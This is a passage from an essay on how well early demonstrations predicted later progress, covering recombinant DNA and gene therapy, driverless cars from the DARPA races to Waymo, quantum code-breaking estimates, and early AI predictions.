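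Robert Swanson, a young investor, was in more of a hurry. Several professors had told him that their work was far from commercial use before he visited Boyer. In the DNA Learning Center's *The meeting that started the first biotech company, Herbert Boyer*, Boyer recalls that he was interested because laboratories always need money. The two men founded Genentech in 1976.

The company's first target was somatostatin, a hormone only 14 amino acids long. Chemists built a gene for it from scratch, and the bacteria made the hormone attached to one of their own proteins. The scientists could then cut it free with a chemical that splits proteins at the amino acid methionine, which somatostatin lacks. They published the result in December 1977. Human insulin followed in September 1978, according to UCSF's *Biotech's Birthplace* (2025), and American regulators approved it in October 1982.

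Cetus, a rival company, had access to the same science. Cohen, who advised Cetus, urged its managers to make human growth hormone, but they declined because they thought too few patients needed it. Genentech made the hormone instead and won approval for it in 1985, according to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation.

The safety rules also affected when results were achieved. Cohen waited more than a year and a half for permission to make a mouse enzyme in bacteria, then succeeded within two months. Some American scientists took their DNA and enzymes to European countries with looser rules. Genentech avoided some of the strictest American rules because it used synthetic genes instead of genes taken from human cells.

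### When the harms did not come

The fears varied widely. Tumor-virus genes in a gut bacterium might spread cancer, or bacteria that made insulin might settle in people's intestines and dangerously lower their blood sugar. In one story, oil-eating bacteria got into an airliner's tank and consumed the fuel while the plane was over the ocean.

The 1973 experiments were strong evidence that biologists could make new hybrids, but much weaker evidence that a hybrid would hurt anyone. For the insulin scenario to happen, bacteria would have to escape, outgrow the microbes already in the gut and release active insulin, which would then have to survive digestion and enter the blood. If, for illustration, each of these five steps had a one-in-ten chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all five would be one in 100,000. Cohen added that gut bacteria have always lived among dead animal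 cells containing insulin genes. If picking up such a gene helped a bacterium, some would probably have kept it already.

Tests supported the optimists. In British studies published in 1975, volunteers swallowed large doses of K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it disappeared from their guts within about a week. In 1977 a workshop of specialists in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. A team at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then tested the original fear by putting the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumor virus, into weakened *E. coli*. Live bacteria carrying one copy of the viral DNA did not infect mice with polyoma, whether swallowed or injected. Some purified forms of the joined DNA did infect mice, but far less efficiently than the virus itself.

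The NIH issued strict guidelines in June 1976 that set four levels of laboratory containment and required specially weakened bacteria for some experiments. It relaxed them substantially in January 1979 and again over the next few years. By 1982 most routine experiments no longer needed its advance approval.

A safe record also has limits as evidence. If each experiment independently has a probability p of causing an accident, the chance of seeing none in N experiments is

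(1 − p)^N

Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3 ÷ N. A million experiments without an accident would therefore suggest, with 95% confidence, that the risk per experiment is below about three in a million. But this estimate applies only to the kinds of experiment that people did, and the moratorium had stopped the two kinds that worried Berg's committee most. The polyoma test was valuable because it examined one of those fears directly.

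The 1974 letter has no forecast ratio because it warned of *potential* hazards without giving a date or a probability. The lack of a disaster therefore doesn't prove its signers wrong. Many of them later thought the risk had been much smaller than they feared. That doesn't settle whether a pause was sensible given what they knew in 1974, which depends on how bad an accident might have been as well as how likely it was.

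### Gene therapy, a slower endpoint

Nirenberg also guessed in his 1967 article that scientists would program cells with synthetic messages within 25 years. He probably meant human cells, since he gave bacteria a separate date. The first approved American trial of gene therapy, which treats a disease by changing the genes in a patient's own cells, began 23 years later, in September 1990. If that trial counts, the ratio of actual to predicted time is 23 ÷ 25, or about 0.9. In the trial, NIH doctors put a working gene into the blood cells of a four-year-old girl with a severe immune deficiency. She also kept receiving a drug that replaced her missing enzyme, so nobody could tell how much the new gene helped.

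A first trial is much easier to reach than a treatment that works. Theodore Friedmann and Richard Roblin argued in *Science* in 1972 that doctors should not yet try gene therapy on people, because too little was known about how genes are controlled. In 1995, after American regulators had approved more than 100 trials, a review panel for the NIH found that none had definitely shown a benefit to patients, and criticized researchers for overselling the field.

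Worse setbacks followed. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a liver disorder, died after a violent immune reaction to the virus that carried the gene into his body. In Paris and London, doctors restored the immune systems of most of the 20 children in two trials, but five of the children later developed leukemia and one of them died. The virus used in these trials had inserted its DNA near genes that control cell growth, a risk researchers had known about but thought small. Biologists had once feared that altered gut bacteria would cause cancer, which never happened, but they underestimated the cancer risk of a treatment that deliberately altered human cells.

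| Endpoint | Date | Years after the March 1973 result |
|---|---|---|
| Human hormone made in bacteria | December 1977 | 4.8 |
| Human insulin made in bacteria | September 1978 | 5.5 |
| Insulin approved in the United States | October 1982 | 9.6 |
| First approved US gene therapy trial | September 1990 | 17.5 |
| First gene therapy approved in the European Union | November 2012 | 39.7 |
| First US approval of a gene therapy for an inherited disease | December 2017 | 44.8 |

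China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, but on disputed evidence. Even if that approval counts, gene therapy took three times as long as insulin to be approved.

The 1973 experiments removed the main obstacle to making human proteins in bacteria. Once biologists could copy a gene and get bacteria to use it, they could grow the bacteria in a tank, purify the protein and discard any batch that failed. The experiments were therefore strong evidence that bacteria would soon be making human proteins. Gene therapy also needed a copied gene, but doctors then had to get it into enough of the right cells and keep it working for years without provoking the immune system or damaging other genes. Cloning a gene in *E. coli* gave almost no evidence of how long those problems would take to solve.

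## Driverless cars, 2004 to 2026: a demonstration that hid most of the remaining work

Gene therapy took decades longer than its first trials suggested, partly because a treatment has to be safe, not just possible. Driverless cars were also delayed. In October 2005, five vehicles drove themselves across 132 miles of the Mojave Desert, where the best had managed seven miles nineteen months earlier. In 2007, six finished a course through traffic in a mock city. Engineers from these races founded much of the industry that followed, and some of them predicted when driverless driving would arrive, which other writers have proposed as a warning sign of AGI. The public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until October 2020. In 2026, the largest service still had trouble with construction zones.

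### Across the desert

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, organized the races. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, but the military fell far short of that goal. For the race on 13 March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to drive itself 142 miles across the desert in under ten hours. The best of the fifteen vehicles, from Carnegie Mellon University, went about seven miles before it took a hairpin turn too fast. Another went into reverse when it encountered sagebrush.

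DARPA doubled the prize and ran a second race on 8 October 2005. DARPA (2006) told Congress that 195 teams applied and 23 started. Teams received the route two hours before the start. It had more than 50 sharp turns and ended in a steep pass with a sheer drop on one side. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. Three other vehicles also finished within the time limit, and a fifth finished the next day. All but one of the 23 went farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

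All of the vehicles were mechanically able to finish, so the race was mostly a contest of software. The lasers on Stanley, a Volkswagen, could measure the ground only about 26 meters ahead, too short a distance for fast driving. Thrun (2010) explains in *Toward Robotic Cars* that his Stanford team's software used a camera to learn the color and texture of ground the lasers had found drivable, then looked for similar ground farther away. It relearned them ten times a second as the desert changed, which let Stanley travel safely at almost 40 miles an hour.

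The team also tracked how far Stanley drove between failures serious enough that a person had to take over. The average was about one mile in December 2004 and 20 miles in July 2005. Stanley had no such failures in the last 418 miles before the qualifying round.

DARPA concluded that the race had shown "conclusively" that vehicles could drive themselves across rugged terrain at useful speeds. It also wrote that building a vehicle that could operate safely in all environments, including cities, remained a challenge.

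### Through a mock city

DARPA held its third race, the Urban Challenge, on 3 November 2007 at a former air base in California. Of the 89 teams that applied, 11 reached the final. Their robots had to follow California's traffic rules, merge, park and take turns at four-way stops, alongside 30 cars that DARPA added with professional drivers. Six robots finished, including Cornell's and MIT's, which bumped sides at low speed.

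Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) describes how it worked. Boss used 17 sensors to track other vehicles and predict where they would be over the next few seconds. It then generated a set of possible paths and chose the best one that avoided a collision. If it got stuck, a recovery program tried increasingly risky maneuvers. On an open road, it first aimed for points farther down its lane, then backed up to get a new view, and eventually made a U-turn.

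This program stepped in 17 times during the 52-mile final, about once every three miles. In 14 of these cases its first attempt worked, and an onlooker would generally not have noticed a problem. The other three were more serious. Twice Boss made a U-turn because it wrongly detected traffic blocking its lane, which added two miles to its route. Boss had also nearly failed to start because a giant video screen was interfering with its GPS, and DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, had to cut the screen's power.

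The engineers knew how much the course had left out. Urmson and colleagues listed pedestrians, traffic lights, hostile drivers and bumper-to-bumper traffic, and wrote that nobody yet had a way to validate such complex software. They still concluded that the question was no longer whether vehicles would drive themselves but "when and where can I get one?" Thrun also thought the main elements were in place, but he warned that every component had to become orders of magnitude more reliable and that the races had not tested rare changes to the road, such as construction zones.

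### From the races to an industry

Google co-founder Larry Page flew in to watch the 2007 final. Two years later he asked Thrun to start a self-driving car project. New Equipment Digest (2017) reports that Thrun's first five hires had all taken part in the Urban Challenge. One was Chris Urmson, who had led the Boss team. Another was Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a driverless motorcycle in 2004 and later built Google's first self-driving car, according to IEEE Spectrum.

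Google's project became the company Waymo in 2016. By then its veterans and their old rivals were starting their own companies. Bryan Salesky, who had led Boss's software, co-founded Argo AI, to which Ford committed up to $1 billion. Jesse Levinson of the Stanford team co-founded Zoox, and Levandowski sold a self-driving truck company to Uber. Urmson co-founded Aurora, and said in April 2017 that the timing was reasonable but that he would not have started such a company two years earlier (Fortune, 2017).

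Tether later compared the two desert races to the Wrights' flights at Kitty Hawk, and the Urban Challenge to Lindbergh's flight to Paris, after which people believed they could make a business of aviation. The comparison may fit better than he intended, because a long delay followed both the Paris flight and the Urban Challenge. Airplanes did not carry paying passengers across the North Atlantic until 1939, twelve years after Lindbergh, and the public waited almost thirteen years after the Urban Challenge for a driverless ride.

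### The dates

General Motors, Boss's main corporate sponsor, offered rides in the car at a Las Vegas electronics show in January 2008 (Maclean's, *GM predicted self-driving vehicles would be on the road by 2018*). CBS News reported that the company planned to test driverless technology by 2015 and have cars on the road around 2018, probably with a driverless mode for highways. Thrun called the goal "technically attainable" but was far from confident that it would be met within a decade (Engadget, *GM plans to have driverless cars on the road by 2018*, 2008). He was running Google's driverless car project a year later, but his doubt about the timing proved correct.

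In September 2012 California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars at Google's headquarters. Google co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience that people would be able to experience the technology within five years, according to the Mountain View Voice (2012). He also predicted that self-driving cars would be commercially available within a decade, according to MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012). He was wrong about when people could experience the technology but right about commercial availability. In October 2015 a reporter asked Urmson, then head of Google's project, when people might be able to buy such a car. Urmson suggested about four years and said his goal was for his 12-year-old son not to need a driver's license, Fortune (2015) reported.

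Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix on 8 October 2020. The table compares forecasts of when driverless cars would first be available with that date. "So far" marks a lower bound.

| Forecast | Made | Date predicted | What happened | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars on the road (General Motors) | January 2008 | about 2018 | public rides, October 2020 | 1.3 |
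| People able to experience it (Brin) | September 2012 | within 5 years | public rides, October 2020 | 1.6 |
| Commercially available (Brin) | September 2012 | within 10 years | paid rides, October 2020 | right; 0.8 if read as 2022 |
| A self-driving car on sale (Urmson) | October 2015 | about 2019 | none on sale by October 2020 | more than 1.25 |
| High-volume car without a steering wheel in a ride service (Ford) | August 2016 | 2021 | Ford closed Argo in October 2022 | 1.9 so far |
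| Driverless taxis in large cities (General Motors) | November 2017 | 2019 | its Cruise unit opened rides in San Francisco, February 2022 | 2.0 |
| Enough cars for a million trips a day (Waymo) | March 2018 | about 2022 | about 70,000 trips a day in November 2026 | 2.2 so far |
| A million robotaxis (Elon Musk, Tesla) | April 2019 | 2020 | not by June 2025, when Tesla's first public rides had an employee aboard | more than 3.6 |

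Forecasts of the first driverless ride were wrong by only a few years, making them far more accurate than most forecasts for fusion power. Forecasts about large fleets were less accurate. They were made later, when forecasters should have known more, but they came from companies competing for investors, staff and customers. The comparison is rough because these forecasts are not a fair sample. In 2017, for example, Salesky dismissed the idea that self-driving cars would be commonplace within a few years.

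### How rarely a car fails

The races showed that a car could drive itself, but not how often it would fail. The formula used earlier for the safety of DNA experiments also applies here: if a car drives n miles without failing, its failure rate per mile is probably below about 3 ÷ n. Stanley's 132 miles therefore showed only that its failure rate was probably below about one every 44 miles.

Human drivers do much better than that. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, put the American rates at 190 reported crashes and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That is one crash every 530,000 miles and one death every 92 million. To show that a driverless car causes deaths no more often, a company would need

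n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

| Miles without a failure | Kind of failure | Worst rate not ruled out |
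|---|---|---|
| 132 (Stanley's race) | a person has to take over | one every 44 miles |
| 418 (Stanley's last tests before qualifying) | a person has to take over | one every 140 miles |
| 1.3 million (Google's test cars, 2009 to 2015) | a death | one every 430,000 miles |
| 275 million (the RAND minimum) | a death | one every 92 million miles |

Even these figures are optimistic, because Google's test cars almost always had a trained operator ready to take over. The formula also assumes that every mile is alike and that the car never changes, but companies keep updating their software and moving into new cities.

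The speed of early progress was also misleading. Stanley's average distance between failures grew twentyfold in seven months. At that rate, it would have passed 530,000 miles, the average distance people drive between reported crashes, in about two more years. But failures are common early in a project, so engineers find them quickly and each repair prevents many more. A problem that occurs once in a million miles takes about a million miles of driving to find, and fixing it barely changes the average. Urmson said in 2017 that getting a car to the point where it "mostly works" was comparatively easy, and that making it work all the time was the hard part.

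RAND later testified that a road test could show that a driverless car had basic driving skills, but not that it was safe. Examiners can accept a short test from a human driver because they already know a lot about people. Someone who can park and merge can usually also recognize a police officer waving traffic to a stop, but nobody could assume this about Boss.

The races were strong evidence that driverless cars were possible, but they gave little indication of when a service would open. Six cars finished the Urban Challenge, and that result was about as likely if a dependable service was twenty years away as if it was five.

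### Half a million rides a week

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in November 2026. That month Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The distance is almost exactly RAND's minimum, but it supports a stronger conclusion about injuries than about deaths. At the national rates, human drivers would have had about 208 reported injuries over 270 million miles, enough to make a large difference easy to detect. They would have had only about three deaths, too few for a useful comparison. Waymo's record includes at least one death, from a crash in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. The injury result comes from Waymo itself and depends on which human drivers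 the company counts as comparable.

Some skeptics were too pessimistic. In 2015, according to Fortune, most car executives expected a commercial driverless car to take a decade or more, but paid rides began five years later. Larry Burns, head of research at General Motors during the races, recalled that car company chiefs at that time expected the technology between 2030 and 2040. He thought Google had brought it forward by at least ten years.

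RAND's *To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect* (2015) correctly warned that companies could not prove relative safety just by driving test cars around. Kalra and Paddock called it "an impossible proposition" to drive enough miles before releasing the cars to consumers. Waymo began carrying passengers without that proof, and most of the miles came from the service itself. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had anticipated that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many driverless cars were on the road.

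Waymo also made rare situations less of a problem. It started in one sunny suburban area that it had mapped in detail, and added cities gradually. When a car can't handle a situation, it can stop and request advice from remote staff. A company can run a useful service this way long before its cars can drive everywhere. Even so, all 270 million miles are less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year.

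Freeways have been harder. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but the department called the repeated incursions into construction zones an imminent hazard because they had continued after an earlier restriction and after the company's attempts to fix similar problems in May.

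Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere but kept driving on city streets. It had offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Thrun had named construction zones as an unsolved problem sixteen years earlier. But like General Motors in 2008, he wrongly expected driverless cars to start on freeways, because limited-access highways were "by far the easiest environments for robotic driving". An ordinary mile of freeway is easier to drive because it has no pedestrians or cross traffic. But a car that can't handle a situation can usually stop on a city street without much danger, while on a freeway it may be in the path of traffic moving at 65 miles an hour.

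## Quantum computers and code-breaking, 1994 to 2026: milestones named in advance

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer break much of the encryption used on the internet. No machine can yet run it on a real key. By 1996 physicists knew that they would first have to get errors below a certain rate, and by 2010 they had estimated that rate at a little under 1%. Google showed in 2024 that it had got errors below the required rate. Naming milestones in advance gave quantum physicists a better idea of the remaining work than driverless car developers had after the Urban Challenge, when nobody could say how much work remained before the cars were reliable.

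### What Shor's algorithm would break

RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of factoring. A user multiplies two large secret prime numbers and publishes the product, N. Anyone can encrypt a message with N, but decrypting it requires the two primes. In RSA-2048, N has 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) puts the best known attack with an ordinary computer at about 2¹¹² operations. At a trillion operations a second, that would take about 160 trillion years.

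Shor turned factoring a number N into a search for a repeating pattern. Dividing successive powers of another number g (g, g², g³ and so on) by N leaves remainders that eventually repeat. With N = 15 and g = 2, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, a cycle of length 4. Raising g to half that length gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With larger numbers, the two numbers found this way usually share factors with N, which an ordinary computer can extract quickly.

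The cycle for a real key is far too long to step through. But a *qubit*, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so a row of qubits can represent a combination of all the powers. Shor's algorithm cancels out the wrong cycle lengths, so measuring the qubits is likely to give the right one.

The algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web traffic, encrypted messages, electronic passports and Bitcoin. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys, so a smaller quantum computer would be enough to break them.

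### The error threshold

Heat, stray fields and imperfect control signals disturb qubits and cause errors. Even on the best machines of 2024, about one in a thousand operations on a pair of qubits failed, while many useful algorithms need fewer than one failure in ten billion operations. Because of these errors, some scientists at first doubted that anyone could build a large quantum computer.

Theorists answered them in 1995 and 1996. *Error correction* spreads the information in one *logical qubit* over many physical qubits and repeatedly checks these for signs of error. The added qubits also make errors, but the *threshold theorem* states that error correction still helps if the physical error rate is below a certain value. Engineers can then make the logical error rate as low as they like by adding qubits, whereas above the threshold, adding qubits raises it.

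The most popular scheme, the surface code, arranges the qubits in a square grid. Its logical error rate is roughly proportional to

(p ÷ threshold)^((d + 1) ÷ 2)

where p is the physical error rate and d, the *distance*, measures the size of the grid, which uses 2d² − 1 qubits. If p is half the threshold, each increase of two in d halves the logical error rate. If p is twice the threshold, each increase doubles it.

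*Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) put the surface code's error threshold at about 0.75%. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), an introductory guide, called a code's threshold the "minimum experimental benchmark" for error correction to become viable. Google also published a roadmap of its planned steps.

People knew the milestone in advance but not when it would be reached. According to *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022), a review of the field, people had expected Google's 72-qubit Bristlecone chip, announced in 2018, to run the surface code. Four years later, the review reported only a small demonstration by another team using 17 qubits.

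### Google's result in 2024

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and Collaborators, 2024) reported surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 on a 105-qubit chip. Each step up in distance cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest code used 101 qubits and had an error rate of 0.143% per correction cycle, which lasted about a millionth of a second. It preserved information 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. The team posted the paper in August, and Google publicized the result that December with its new chip, Willow.

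In the paper, the team described its performance as something that "can scale in principle, but which we must now scale in practice". The team had built a memory but had not computed anything with its logical qubit. Reaching one error in a million cycles would take a distance of 27, or 1,457 physical qubits for each logical one. Tests with a simpler code also revealed bursts of errors about once an hour, which the team could not explain.

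Factoring RSA-2048 requires an error rate far below one in a million. Craig Gidney of Google assumed one in 10¹⁵ and allowed 1,352 physical qubits for each active logical qubit. At the 2024 chip's rate of improvement, the formula gives a distance of about 81 to reach that error rate, or about 13,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. Better hardware would narrow this gap quickly, because halving the physical error rate would cut the logical error rate at distance 27 by a factor of 2¹⁴, or about 16,000.

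Several experts in a survey discussed below called Willow a major milestone. One of them, Bill Coish of McGill University, thought the remaining limitations were "primarily at the level of engineering" and expected someone to break RSA within 15 to 20 years. But many specialists were already convinced that a large machine was possible, so for them Willow mostly confirmed what they expected. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) had said in January 2024 that there was no known fundamental barrier, and that security managers should ask "when" and not "if".

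Machines that use single atoms as qubits have since operated below threshold too, with up to about 500 qubits, according to *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, though without computing with them.

### A smaller target

While engineers improved the hardware, theorists reduced the size of the machine needed. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that factoring RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under one million, with a running time of less than a week. The hardware assumptions were the same, so the reduction came from better methods.

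Most researchers had assumed that factoring a 2,048-bit number required at least 2,048 logical qubits, to hold numbers of that size. In 2024 three researchers, Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, found a way to work with small pieces and approximate the result. Their method needed far more operations, but Gidney cut these by a factor of more than 100. He also packed idle qubits more tightly:

| Part of the machine | Logical qubits | Physical qubits for each | Total |
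|---|---|---|---|
| Idle storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Active storage | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Workspace | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Whole machine | 1,537 | | 897,864 |

He rounded this up to a million to leave some slack.

Google's leading chip had 53 working qubits in 2019 and 105 in 2024. While that number doubled, the estimated number needed for code-breaking fell twentyfold. Counting qubits understates the hardware progress, since the newer qubits also make fewer errors, but the calculations clearly closed much of the gap. In 1940, Frisch and Peierls similarly made the atomic bomb look much closer by recalculating its critical mass.

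Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) lowered the estimate to 100,000 by assuming connections between distant qubits, which allow more efficient error-correcting codes. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives about 23,000 for a design in which one of the two main types of error never happens, and about 45,000 under less favorable assumptions.

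| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | superconducting grid, 0.1% errors |
| Gidney, May 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | the same |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | 100,000 | about a month | each qubit linked to ten others |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | movable atoms |
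| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | 23,000 | 3 days | cat qubits without bit-flips |

A design that needs fewer qubits isn't necessarily easier to build. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, point out that nobody has built superconducting chips with the connections the 100,000-qubit design needs. They think a plain grid of half a million qubits is probably more feasible, and calculate that such a machine could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in about 20 minutes. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, notes that Gidney's figure assumes a chip with no defective qubits.

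Babbush and his colleagues, most of whom work at Google, withheld their circuits and instead released a cryptographic proof that they have circuits of the stated size. They argued that the field should stop publishing details of better attacks. Physicists made the same choice about fission in 1940. Withholding details may keep the methods from attackers, but it also makes progress harder for outsiders to follow.

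### What the surveys recorded

Since 2019, Canada's Global Risk Institute has published surveys asking experts how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to factor RSA-2048 in under 24 hours. Respondents choose from probability ranges, so each average has a low and a high estimate. The average high estimate for the next ten years was 31% in 2023 and 34% in 2024 (Mosca and Piani, 2024, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*). It rose to 49% in the next survey, published in March 2026, according to Ivezic's (2026) review of the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. The low estimate rose from 19% to 28%. The experts cited Willow and Gidney's 2025 paper as reasons.

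In odds, the high estimate rose from about 0.52 to 0.96 and the low one from 0.23 to 0.39. The news of that year therefore moved the panel about as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.7 to 1.9. That is a modest shift for a milestone physicists had wanted for almost thirty years, and it may overstate the effect of the news. The ten-year window moves forward each year, so the estimates can rise even if no expert's expected date changes. The panel also shrank from 37 experts in 2023 to 26, so two or three people could noticeably change the average.

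The surveys of 2019 to 2021 gave a higher probability of a code-breaking quantum computer by the mid-2030s than later surveys did. The survey team attributes the dip in 2022 and 2023 to lower expectations after the pandemic. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that the team has a commercial interest, because its company sells products that protect against quantum attacks.

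The question's 24-hour limit is also a problem. It would exclude Gidney's machine, which would need about five days to factor a key, even though an attacker with a valuable target would probably be willing to wait that long.

### Deadlines and two surprises

Michele Mosca, one of the survey's authors, proposed a simple rule for when to worry. Data is at risk if

years it must stay secret + years needed to change the encryption > years until the machine exists

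because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later. If medical records must stay private for ten years and a hospital needs eight years to replace its systems, it should already have started if the machine is less than 18 years away.

Governments set deadlines on this basis without waiting for a firm forecast. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed discouraging the vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035. The European Union wants operators of critical infrastructure to replace theirs by the end of 2030, and Canada wants its government's high-priority systems done by the end of 2031. Gidney did not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supported NIST's dates because he preferred security "to not be contingent on progress being slow".

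In December 2026 US officials urged a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption because of findings from AI testing, not a new quantum computer. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers testing their unreleased AI models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. On 2 December the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their transition immediately. They already faced a 1 January deadline (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The next day NIST (2026) asked organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. The two companies moved their own transition from several years away to the first half of 2027. They and the government said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they have not published the details.

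A separate discovery concerned the replacement encryption. NIST's new standards rely on *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Certain searches in these grids appear hard even for quantum computers. To save space, the standards use structured lattices, which have extra mathematical patterns. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, that exploits these patterns. As keys get longer, its running time grows much more slowly than cryptographers had thought possible.

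CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the algorithm needs vastly more computation at the key sizes in use than older attacks do, and those are already impractical. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a panel member, told Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough*, that it would take something "like a computer much larger than the observable universe". But the panel expects the attack to improve. It advised continuing the transition, using the highest security level each application can support, and standardizing alternatives based on different mathematics. NIST remains confident in its standards.

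Nobody could have foreseen either discovery from the milestones on the hardware roadmaps. Those milestones measured progress toward a machine that runs Shor's algorithm, but both discoveries came from new mathematics.

### What naming the milestones achieved

Naming milestones in advance mainly helped experts agree on what had happened. They could check Google's claim against a condition that theorists had stated decades earlier, and then argue about what the result implied. AI researchers had no such condition in 2023, when they disagreed over whether a language model showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Fixing a criterion in advance also leaves less room for hindsight, which is one reason for AI companies to set the thresholds in their safety policies before a model reaches them.

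The threshold also came with a formula that engineers can use to estimate how many more qubits they need, or how much better each one must be. The driverless car races had no such formula. The estimate still depends on errors behaving as the formula assumes. The hourly bursts of errors on Google's chip did not fit that assumption, and like a driverless car's rare failures, they appeared only in very long tests.

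Naming the milestone in advance helped much less in predicting when it would be reached. Google's result came twenty-eight years after the threshold theorem, and nothing in the theorem indicated that it would take so long. Changes in the estimated size of a machine that could break RSA-2048 have been just as hard to predict. The estimate fell about 1,500-fold between 2019 and early 2026 if we count the smallest design by Cain and colleagues, which needs about 13,000 atoms but would run much more slowly than their larger one.

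Nobody can yet score the final forecast, because no known quantum computer can factor RSA-2048. The survey's latest ten-year window runs until about 2036, and even then one outcome will not show whether 28% or 49% was a good estimate. The date of the first such machine may also be uncertain, since a government that built one would have good reason to hide it. Most of the 22 experts who answered a question about secret research thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more.

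## AI's own milestones, 1956 to 2025: what researchers concluded from them

AI researchers have mostly judged how much work remains by what the latest program could do, with nothing like the quantum error threshold to guide them, and they have often judged badly. In 1957 two founders of the field expected a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 2022 a group of expert forecasters thought an AI would need thirteen years to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, but AI reached that level in three.

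### Four predictions from 1957

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw finished the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. Checking every possible proof would have taken far too long, so the program worked backward from the theorem. It looked for a statement that would imply the theorem, then for another that would imply that statement, until it reached an axiom or a theorem it already had. It used rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, to choose which steps to try first. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. According to Newell in *This Could Be Important*, people had believed since Aristotle that reasoning was the glory of human intelligence. A program that could reason therefore seemed to have done the hardest part already.

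On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh, which Simon and Newell (1958) published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes it at length. Besides the Logic Theorist, Simon mentioned a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. He warned that successful examples were "still very few", then made four predictions for the next ten years.

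| Prediction for 1967 | What happened | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 | 39.5 ÷ 10 = 4.0 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a 63-year-old problem in algebra, in 1996; AI solved much more famous problems in 2026 | 3.9 or 6.9, depending on what counts as important |
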